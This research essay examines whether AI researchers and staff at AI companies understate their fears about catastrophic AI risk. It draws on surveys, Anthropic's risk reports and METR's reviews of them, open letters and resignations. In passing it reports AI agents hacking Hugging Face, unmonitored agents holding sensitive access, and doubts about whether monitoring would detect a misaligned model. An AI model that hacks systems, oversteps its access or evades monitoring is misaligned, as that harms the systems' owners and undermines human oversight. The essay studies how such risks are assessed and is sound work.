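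One result from the 2023 survey may help explain why a researcher might be more guarded under her own name. Of 671 respondents asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher who voices such concerns publicly could reasonably expect many colleagues to think less of her. But 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it does, so she would probably risk less by calling for more safety work than by predicting disaster.

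These answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026.

A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is newer than the AI Impacts survey and about 50% larger, with more than 4,000 respondents. It asked for opinions about AI's future but not for probabilities, so it has no median to compare with AI Impacts' 5%. AI Impacts criticises its 4% response rate and says the organisers apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. A low response rate doesn't by itself mean a large bias, because only the ratio between the pessimists' response rate and the others' matters. But when few people respond, a difference of a few percentage points between those rates can cause a large bias. With a 4% response rate, pessimists would reply at 61% of the others' rate if roughly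 3 in every 100 pessimists and 5 in every 100 others answered.

### Experts, forecasters and safety leaders

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophes, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause one by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. The chances of AI causing one by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%, respectively.

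The panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters earned their reputations mainly by forecasting world politics, so few of them can have an AI career to protect. Their higher figure fits the idea that experts understate the danger, but the gap is small. The public has even less at stake professionally, yet gave a much lower figure. The median expert also can't have halved a real estimate to reach 62%, because that estimate would have been 124%.

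Experts sound far more alarmed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists usually rate anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then rate again. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

The definition of catastrophe accounts for much of the contrast. It included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). Someone could therefore expect AI to wreck privacy everywhere without expecting it to kill anybody. The 18 risks also overlap. If they were independent, a 10% chance of each would imply an 85% chance of at least one, but that chance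 could be close to 10% if the same few events would set off all of them.

Leaders in AI safety answered the February 2026 survey before a private conference on threats to humanity's survival. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause, not only AI. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

| Respondents | Event | Median estimate |
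|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment because of AI | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Experts on the forecasting panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |

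A future in which people survive but permanently lose control counts in the first and third rows but not the second. This distinction matters a lot to some respondents. One of the safety leaders put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even be bad.

If researchers' true median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome were 25%, non-response could not plausibly explain why the median in the 2023 survey was only 5%. Only about one in ten respondents put the chance at 25% or more, so researchers with such estimates would have to have responded at a ninth of the others' rate, or 3% against 27%. If respondents had instead understated their estimates, a typical researcher would have to believe the risk was five times as high as she reported on an anonymised form.

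Selection explains much of why the estimates were high, since people who go to a conference on human extinction have mostly decided already that the danger is serious. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of beliefs and had then asked them to read essays promoting those beliefs. An organiser accepted that the group was selected but thought many had answered before reading much. The organisers also published only the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. Employees of AI companies might have been more likely to refuse, but so might people with unfashionably low estimates. High estimates don't seem to embarrass people in this community. One participant in the online discussion of the results openly put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%.

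Differences in knowledge could matter too. In an early 2025 survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such concepts. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they might not have learned the vocabulary because they find the subject implausible, in which case teaching it to them would change little.

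Even experts who know the arguments can disagree widely about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical of the danger. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers chose people for their disagreement, so the gap isn't typical of the field. But even if every sceptic had reported only half the risk they believed in, their real figure would be 0.24%, still far below the worried group's 20%.

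### Where company staff are missing

The people with the most to lose by voicing pessimism work at the companies that build the most powerful models, and few of them appear in any of these surveys. Bensinger asked a contact at DeepMind to pass on his questionnaire, but no respondent named DeepMind as an employer. OpenAI staff did take part, and their median answer to his second question was 26%, the same as the median for all respondents who named an employer other than MIRI.

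The forecasting panel's organizers tried harder to recruit from industry but also had trouble. Murphy and colleagues report how many of the people they identified in each field completed at least one survey.

| Field | People identified | People who took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |

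When only one in 30 people takes part in a survey, those who do may be unusual in ways that no weighting can correct, even if the others had ordinary reasons to decline. A busy engineer may not want to fill in a long survey every month, and economists and policy analysts are more used to answering questions like these.

The panel also over-represents people with ties to Effective Altruism, which pulls its results in the other direction. It deliberately defines such ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting this group down to its proper size, together with their other adjustments, hardly changed the results. However, they analysed the panel's first three surveys, which were about AI's progress and adoption. Safety researchers and economists may agree on how many working hours AI will assist in 2030 but disagree about whether it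 will kill people.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of panellists with such ties put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, and 30% of the others do. Panellists with such ties made up 28% of those who responded but 14% of the target group. Without weighting, 38% of the panel would put the risk at 10% or more, and weighting would lower that to 34%. The four-point error is worth correcting, but it would be much smaller than the differences that wording and definitions make.

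In the 2023 researcher survey, the best available comparison between people inside and outside industry, company researchers and academics both gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. If company researchers were lowering their estimates to suit an employer, their median should have been below the academics'. They were slightly more hopeful about an extremely good outcome, giving it a median of about 13%, compared with the academics' 10%.

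This counts against heavy shading, but the median is an insensitive measure here. Many people answer 5% because it is a round number, so a group's median can stay at 5% even if a fair number of its members lower their answers from 10% to 5% or from 5% to 2%. "Industry" also covers any company whose researchers publish, including many that have never built a powerful model and would not care what their staff think about extinction risk.

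The forecasting panel could compare staff of the leading AI companies with everyone else, but its published results on catastrophe don't separate the two groups. In its first three surveys, only 20 of the 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If all 20 answered the question about catastrophe and half of them saw a risk of 10% or more, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points, so the true share among staff at these companies could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

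## Risk assessments made inside AI companies

Few staff at the leading AI companies answer outside surveys about risk, but their employers sometimes ask them whether a particular model is dangerous. The company can use their answers to help decide whether to release the model and how closely to guard it.

### From threshold to published report

A company first decides which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection and writes down a threshold for each, as Anthropic does in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: models acting against their developers' intentions, models automating research, and models helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. An employee who fears something else, such as mass persuasion, may have no threshold to cite.

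The wording of a threshold can also leave out a risk that people worry about. In February 2026 Anthropic asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate research. METR objected that a model could speed up AI progress enormously without meeting this threshold, by running all the experiments while people set only the overall direction. An engineer who feared this could truthfully have answered that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

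Next, staff test the model, often in a hurry. Sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. A tester who suspects a problem but can't demonstrate it by the deadline can report only a suspicion.

If the tests are inconclusive, the company asks its staff for their judgment, but some of the most worried may have already left. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI and only about 16 remained. He described those who left as "individually giving up".

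Executives then decide whether to approve the model, usually from a summary. Suppose ten engineers put the chance of a serious accident at 1% and two put it at 30%. The executives may read only that most staff consider the risk low, which is accurate but omits the two higher estimates. The company chooses the wording again when it publishes its reasoning.

How hard it is to dissent depends partly on what the dissent would trigger. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who complained that Anthropic's current policy had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change gives a worried employee less power to stop a release, but it may make her more willing to speak, because her answer is less likely to disrupt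 her colleagues' plans.

### Surveys of Anthropic's own researchers

Anthropic has included an internal survey in its system cards since at least May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The results for two later models show how much the answers can depend on the survey procedure.

| Model | Staff asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 7 | Could it completely automate a junior researcher's work? | None said yes |
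| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), at first | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools? | 11 said "unlikely", 5 gave other answers |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after follow-up | 16 | The same | 15 said "unlikely", 1 never directly answered |

Anthropic published the Sonnet 4.5 answers without names. Six of the seven researchers estimated how much the model had raised their productivity, with answers ranging from 15% to about 100%. In such a small group, colleagues could probably guess who had said what. The group was also too small to rule out substantial disagreement among the rest of the staff. If one researcher in five thought the model could do a junior colleague's job, a random group of seven would include none of them about a fifth of the time.

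For Claude Opus 4.5, released between the two models in the table, Anthropic's test was whether a majority thought the model couldn't replace a junior researcher and a majority put the speed-up below threefold. In a group of 16, the result would have been the same even if seven people had said the model could replace a junior researcher. One critic pointed out that even a quarter of staff saying so would be strong evidence.

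The wording of the Opus 4.6 survey also suggested which answer Anthropic expected. The first lines described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" a stricter safety level, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this might lead some people to understate what the model could do. It recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a lowest option of "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1%.

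Anthropic followed up only with the five people who had given higher answers, which can lower the number of higher answers even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose one in five respondents had misread the question and would switch sides once somebody explained it. One of the five would move down, and about two of the other 11 would move up. Following up with everyone would leave about six higher answers, while following up with only the five would leave four.

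The follow-ups may still have produced the right result. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or rated the model lower on reflection. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the risk report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

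It isn't obvious which answer an Anthropic researcher would find easier to give. Saying that a model can replace a junior colleague is high praise for the company's product, but it also calls for stricter precautions, so both an enthusiast and a pessimist could give that answer.

More recent evidence suggests that staff aren't playing down how much AI helps them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, started from an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Computing power, which also contributes to progress, was not growing faster, so the rate at which researchers found better methods must have risen two- to threefold. If researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply labour by four to nine. Cotra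 raised this to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The calculation is rough, and staff who report their speed-up candidly might still understate the danger.

### A public report and a private one

In July 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for research automation. A model now crosses it if AI's abilities are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own work plausibly explains the speedup. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

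*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version Anthropic shared with METR was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

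The public wording stated the central estimate accurately, but readers couldn't tell from it whether Anthropic was well short of its threshold or almost at it. An Anthropic researcher who believed the company had already crossed the threshold would have found some support in the private version but none in that public sentence.

Outsiders later came closer to her view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. METR estimated a speed-up of about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

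By then Anthropic had told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue a company that hides a known risk, so omitting this one from the filing was riskier than disclosing it.

### METR's October review

The August report also covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. To support the "low" rating, Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

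Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The shared verdict of "low" doesn't show that METR's main reason for it weakens as models become more capable.

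The three reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since describing gaps in monitoring could help somebody exploit them.

Jurkovic and colleagues had no special access for the review beyond that internal report, and they described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact it but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

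### Whether reviewers face similar costs

An outside reviewer can lose access to Anthropic, though not a job there. METR's agreements with the company have varied a good deal within one year.

| Subject and date of review | What METR used | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Research automation by Opus 4.6, May 2026 | Risk report, non-public supplement, correspondence, other evidence | Veto and redaction, neither used |
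| Research ability of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview, ten working days of testing | Could review and edit |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal risk report | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| Acceleration of research, November 2026 | Private risk report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Redaction, used heavily |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the review with the deepest access and also the one Anthropic redacted most. It states its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Although this reason doesn't favor either view of the risk, redacting on this basis probably removes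 more alarming evidence than reassuring evidence, because data showing how AI has sped up research would help a competitor much more than data showing that it hasn't.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted important evidence and describe some of what was missing, whereas former OpenAI employees under secret agreements could not even tell readers that they were withholding something. The redacted evidence might not have settled the question, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

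Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough to act as a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audits would normally have to step aside. Anthropic can also withdraw whatever authority it gives METR.

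These ties could make a reviewer reluctant to embarrass friends, whatever her contract allows. Money seems a weaker influence. METR (2026) states that it did the Mythos 5.1 evaluation under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

METR's record gives some support to both sides. It has harshly criticized Anthropic's reasoning in public, but it agreed with the company's overall risk rating in May, October and November. A timid reviewer would probably agree, but so would an honest one if the risk really was low. METR also doesn't seem to lean towards alarm. Mowshowitz was surprised that its staff had not expected research to speed up so much.

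A reviewer also needs employees to talk to her, and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Korbak may have made some of them warier of doing so.

### Research that stays inside

Companies also decide which of their own studies to publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, resigned in September 2025. His farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

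Four sources told Wired, which first reported the story, that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. At least one member of the team besides Cunningham had also left. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had only expanded the team's scope. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that soon after Cunningham left, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects".

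Kwon's memo is consistent with either account. A company could sincerely want its economists to propose remedies, and the search for one could delay a study of job losses for months. A list of finished studies, with their results and publication dates, would be better evidence than anyone's description of the mood at the company. If OpenAI published welcome results more readily than unwelcome ones, the public record would mislead readers even if each published study were accurate, just as it does when people with different views speak up at different rates.

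Cunningham's complaint was about economics, and OpenAI may treat studies of catastrophic risk differently. But Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for human-level AI, also gave "more freedom to publish" as a reason for leaving in 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. OpenAI lost an internal critic when Cunningham left, but he now works at METR, which evaluates companies like OpenAI.

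AI companies sometimes publish facts that embarrass them. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million chats with contractors over 11 months with its filters against biological weapons off. It also described unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, a case Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A company that wanted only to reassure readers would have left both out. But admitting specific failures is different from admitting that staff disagree about the overall danger.

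### Engineers and managers at NASA

Engineers and managers in the same organisation can estimate risk very differently, as they did in the space shuttle programme. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which is equivalent to about one loss in 270 years of daily launches.

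NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, about one for every 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the true risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

Fear of speaking up is only one possible explanation for the gap, and it fits some of the facts badly. Feynman once asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight from being completed. With their manager in the room, two engineers wrote about 1 in 200 and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he couldn't quantify it, then gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued against launching in the cold, but managers overruled them and approved the launch.

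Feynman suggested that NASA's managers may have shaded their estimates to assure the government of the agency's success and keep its funding. He also suggested that they may have believed their own figure, which would mean that they had hardly communicated with their engineers.

The two groups also reasoned differently. Some officials argued that a vehicle carrying people had to be extremely reliable, which treats a requirement as if it were a measurement. A safety officer started from the record of earlier rockets, about 1 in 25 of which had failed, and lowered the estimate to about 1 in 100 to allow for the extra care NASA took.

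In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan put more weight on habit. She argued that both engineers and managers had come to treat damage to the boosters' seals as normal because shuttles kept returning safely despite it. If she was right, anonymity would not have changed their answers.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy at an AI company. Anonymity would help engineers who are afraid to speak up, but if managers discount what engineers tell them openly, the company would have to publish the engineers' estimates separately. Even then, readers might not know whom to believe, because AI engineers have no record of catastrophes comparable to the thousands of rocket launches that NASA's engineers could check their figure against.

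## What happened when employees spoke together or after leaving

If fear keeps worried employees quiet, more of them should speak once speaking becomes safer. The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) why they might then do so all at once. In his account, each person hides an unpopular view until a certain number of others, her threshold, have voiced it. This threshold is lower for people who hold the view more strongly or expect to suffer less for voicing it.

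In a hypothetical group of ten worried employees, each will speak only after a certain number of the others have, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks first, the one with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually all ten have spoken. If the second employee instead needs two others to speak before she does, only the first employee speaks. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten are as worried as before, but an outsider hears from one employee instead of ten.

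Kuran used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many dissidents. It also makes a sudden burst of concern hard to interpret. The number of people speaking out could jump from one to ten whether one employee became a little more worried or a little less afraid of her manager. Public concern can also exceed private concern, because once a view is popular, people who don't hold it may say they do to fit in.

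An open letter can overcome a gap in the thresholds if an organiser collects names privately and publishes them together, because nobody has to go first. In the second example, each of the ten would have nine companions and nobody needs more than nine, so all ten would sign. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees used similar reasoning in a letter on military AI. They alleged that US officials were playing the companies off against each other, and wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

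### Thirteen signatures, then 1,134

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Eight had already left their companies, and six of them gave their names. Of the five who still worked at an AI company, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously.

Two years later far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and most gave their names. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir posted on 28 July 2026, 24% of signers were anonymous. All four current OpenAI employees who signed in 2024 had withheld their names, compared with 58 of 330 this time. The named signers include "Roon", an OpenAI employee's online pseudonym. The last column of the table comes from Andrew Trask's count, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Trask used LinkedIn headcounts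 and slightly later signature totals.

| Company | Signers | Anonymous | Anonymous share | Signers as a share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | No figure |

Google's high anonymous share is what one would expect if DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticising the company made staff nervous. But people too frightened to sign even anonymously don't appear in the table, so a company where only the boldest employees sign could have a low anonymous share. That may be why Anthropic's anonymous share is higher than OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's chief executive signed by name. The fraction of staff who signed was about three times as large at Anthropic as at OpenAI, so Anthropic's list probably includes more cautious people.

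The list kept growing after publication, but not by much. It had 1,224 signatures a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. In September Nolan still put the total at "more than 1,300". If thousands of employees had only been waiting for others to sign first, more of them should have joined over those five days than the roughly 190 who did, since more than 1,000 colleagues had already signed. Perhaps most of those who were waiting had signed before publication, because Bloomberg had already reported that the letter was circulating. An employee may also care less about 1,000 strangers than about whether the five people on her own team have signed. Many of the rest may have disagreed with the letter or never read it.

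### What the two letters asked for

The 2024 signers said AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that losing control of AI could result in human extinction. They wanted the companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that covered criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way to report concerns and support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Employees who signed were criticising their own employers and asking them to give up some of their power over staff.

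The 2026 letter says that competition prevents anyone from slowing down alone, and it accuses no company of wrongdoing. It asks the US government, not employers, to act, and only by helping to develop tools that would make a slowdown possible. It does not mention extinction, and the closest it comes is a "real risk" that AI advances faster than people can understand or control it.

Mowshowitz thinks the milder wording was right, because many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop". Nate Soares of MIRI called the result "softpedaling". He objected to the opening, which describes a better future as possible but "not guaranteed", when experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or over 90%. He argued that engineers who disagreed that much about a bridge's safety would not begin by praising the commute it might provide. He also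 suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the Hugging Face hack, while some signers meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought this was deliberate.

The public comments that 70 signers added show differences of opinion that the shared text conceals. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely but took the risk of catastrophe seriously. The letter all three signed understates Edwards-Appell's concern, but counting every signer as a pessimist would overstate the group's. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,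 OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of the signers and said that they didn't want a pause.

### Why so many more people signed

The second list of signatories was 87 times as long as the first, and AI companies have grown far less than that since 2024. The organisers of the first letter may have approached only a few people. Employees may also have become more worried, executives may have made the position safer to hold, or the second letter's milder request may have attracted people who would have refused to sign the first.

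Employees had new reasons to worry. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 21 July, a week before the letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the hack "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in a comment on the letter. But few other commenters mentioned it. More wrote about the speed of progress, which had alarmed some of them for longer. Stephanie Chan, a Google research scientist, wrote that the technology had surprised her every few months for years.

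Executives had also spoken before the petition launched. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, Axios reported. OpenAI had answered the 2024 letter by saying that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Engadget. It responded to the petition by saying the world might one day need to slow AI development, and offered to help build the tools. Anthropic said it supported the petition. Anhata Rooprai's Reuters report on the launch includes statements from both companies but none from Google or Meta.

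Signers at Anthropic and OpenAI were less likely to stay anonymous (22%) than signers at Google and Meta (31% combined), as would be expected if an employer's approval makes people willing to give their names. But the whole difference comes from Google. Meta's anonymous share is as low as OpenAI's, though Meta had only 62 signers and some of its senior researchers were among them.

A protest at Google suggests that executives' approval isn't essential. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) cites the organisers of a letter as saying that hundreds of the company's AI researchers signed it in April 2026. The letter urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work while management was negotiating a deal for it, and it preceded the summer's incidents. But Google staff had done this before, in 2018, when thousands signed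 a letter against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Joining an established tradition of objecting to military contracts may feel safer than telling colleagues that their work could kill everyone.

The incidents, the executives' support and the softer text all came within a few months, so the two totals can't show how much each contributed. The softer wording probably explains much of the rise from 13 to 1,134, because it changed both what people had to believe and whom they had to criticise. A better test would have been to offer the 2024 text to the same employees in July 2026. If few had signed it, the rise would be weak evidence that AI staff had become freer to criticise their companies.

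At least three critics of the industry were able to work in it after signing the 2024 letter. On the 2026 list, Nanda is still listed under Google, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both former OpenAI employees, are listed under Anthropic. They fared better than many corporate whistleblowers, though other signers may have fared worse.

The list's 272 named signers at OpenAI also include all three safety researchers whom the company fired in the autumn, as well as its chief scientist, who kept his job. Outspoken employees are more likely both to sign letters and to get into disputes with managers, so the overlap is poor evidence that signing led to the dismissals.

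### What people say once they have left

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* by name while he worked at Anthropic. He resigned six weeks later, on 8 September, and his posts about it reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, a stronger position than any in the July letter.

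Coxon's statement doesn't prove that he had been holding back. In July he could only accept or reject somebody else's text, and he may have become more worried afterwards. People who have just given up a very good job also have a reason to describe the danger in terms that justify leaving.

Coxon did accuse other people of shading their views. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is unusually direct testimony that experts understate their concern, although it comes from one person and he names nobody. The colleagues who confided in him may have been more worried than most, or may have exaggerated their fears to a sympathetic listener. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so if he is right, some of the calm there is sincere.

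Several people who kept their jobs made public statements that were just as alarming. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10%. Hubinger also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). In February an OpenAI engineer posted, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing", KFGO reported.

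Coxon told the BBC that without a slowdown soon there was "a strong chance" of humanity's end, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Hubinger's estimate was at least as specific. After leaving, Coxon mainly added an accusation that both companies were behaving irresponsibly and an appeal to other researchers to reconsider what they were doing. So leaving may free people more to criticise an employer than to say how dangerous they think AI is. That would fit the contracts, which forbid criticism of a company but not pessimism about the technology.

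Hubinger and Clark are senior and hard to replace, however, and a junior engineer might not feel as safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, the most worried people are also among the best protected, and outsiders are hearing more of the concern than they would if junior staff were the most worried.

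Neither open letter names a model, and criticism of particular models still seems to reach the public mostly through reporters. Axios relied on more than two dozen sources for its November report on staff doubts about unreleased models, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026).

### Why leavers are not a fair sample

Not everyone who resigns in protest is a pessimist about AI catastrophe. According to Bark Communications, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team and left in February 2026, wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises. The same month, a researcher left OpenAI because she feared advertising in ChatGPT could be used to manipulate people. Liguori left Google over its military contracts.

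The attention a resignation gets is a poor guide to what the person knows. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's departure with earlier ones, starting with AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023. Hinton had no public backlash against AI to build on, while Coxon posted months after most Americans had turned against new data centres. The larger audience also makes resigning publicly more rewarding than it was in 2023.

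A hypothetical example shows how much employees who publicly explain why they left can differ from those who stay. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are pessimists. In one year, 10% of the pessimists and 5% of the others leave, or 30 pessimists and 35 others. Pessimists are then 46% of the leavers. If ten of those pessimists publish their reasons and only one of the other leavers does, pessimists write 91% of the published explanations. Among the remaining staff, the share of pessimists falls only from 30% to 29%.

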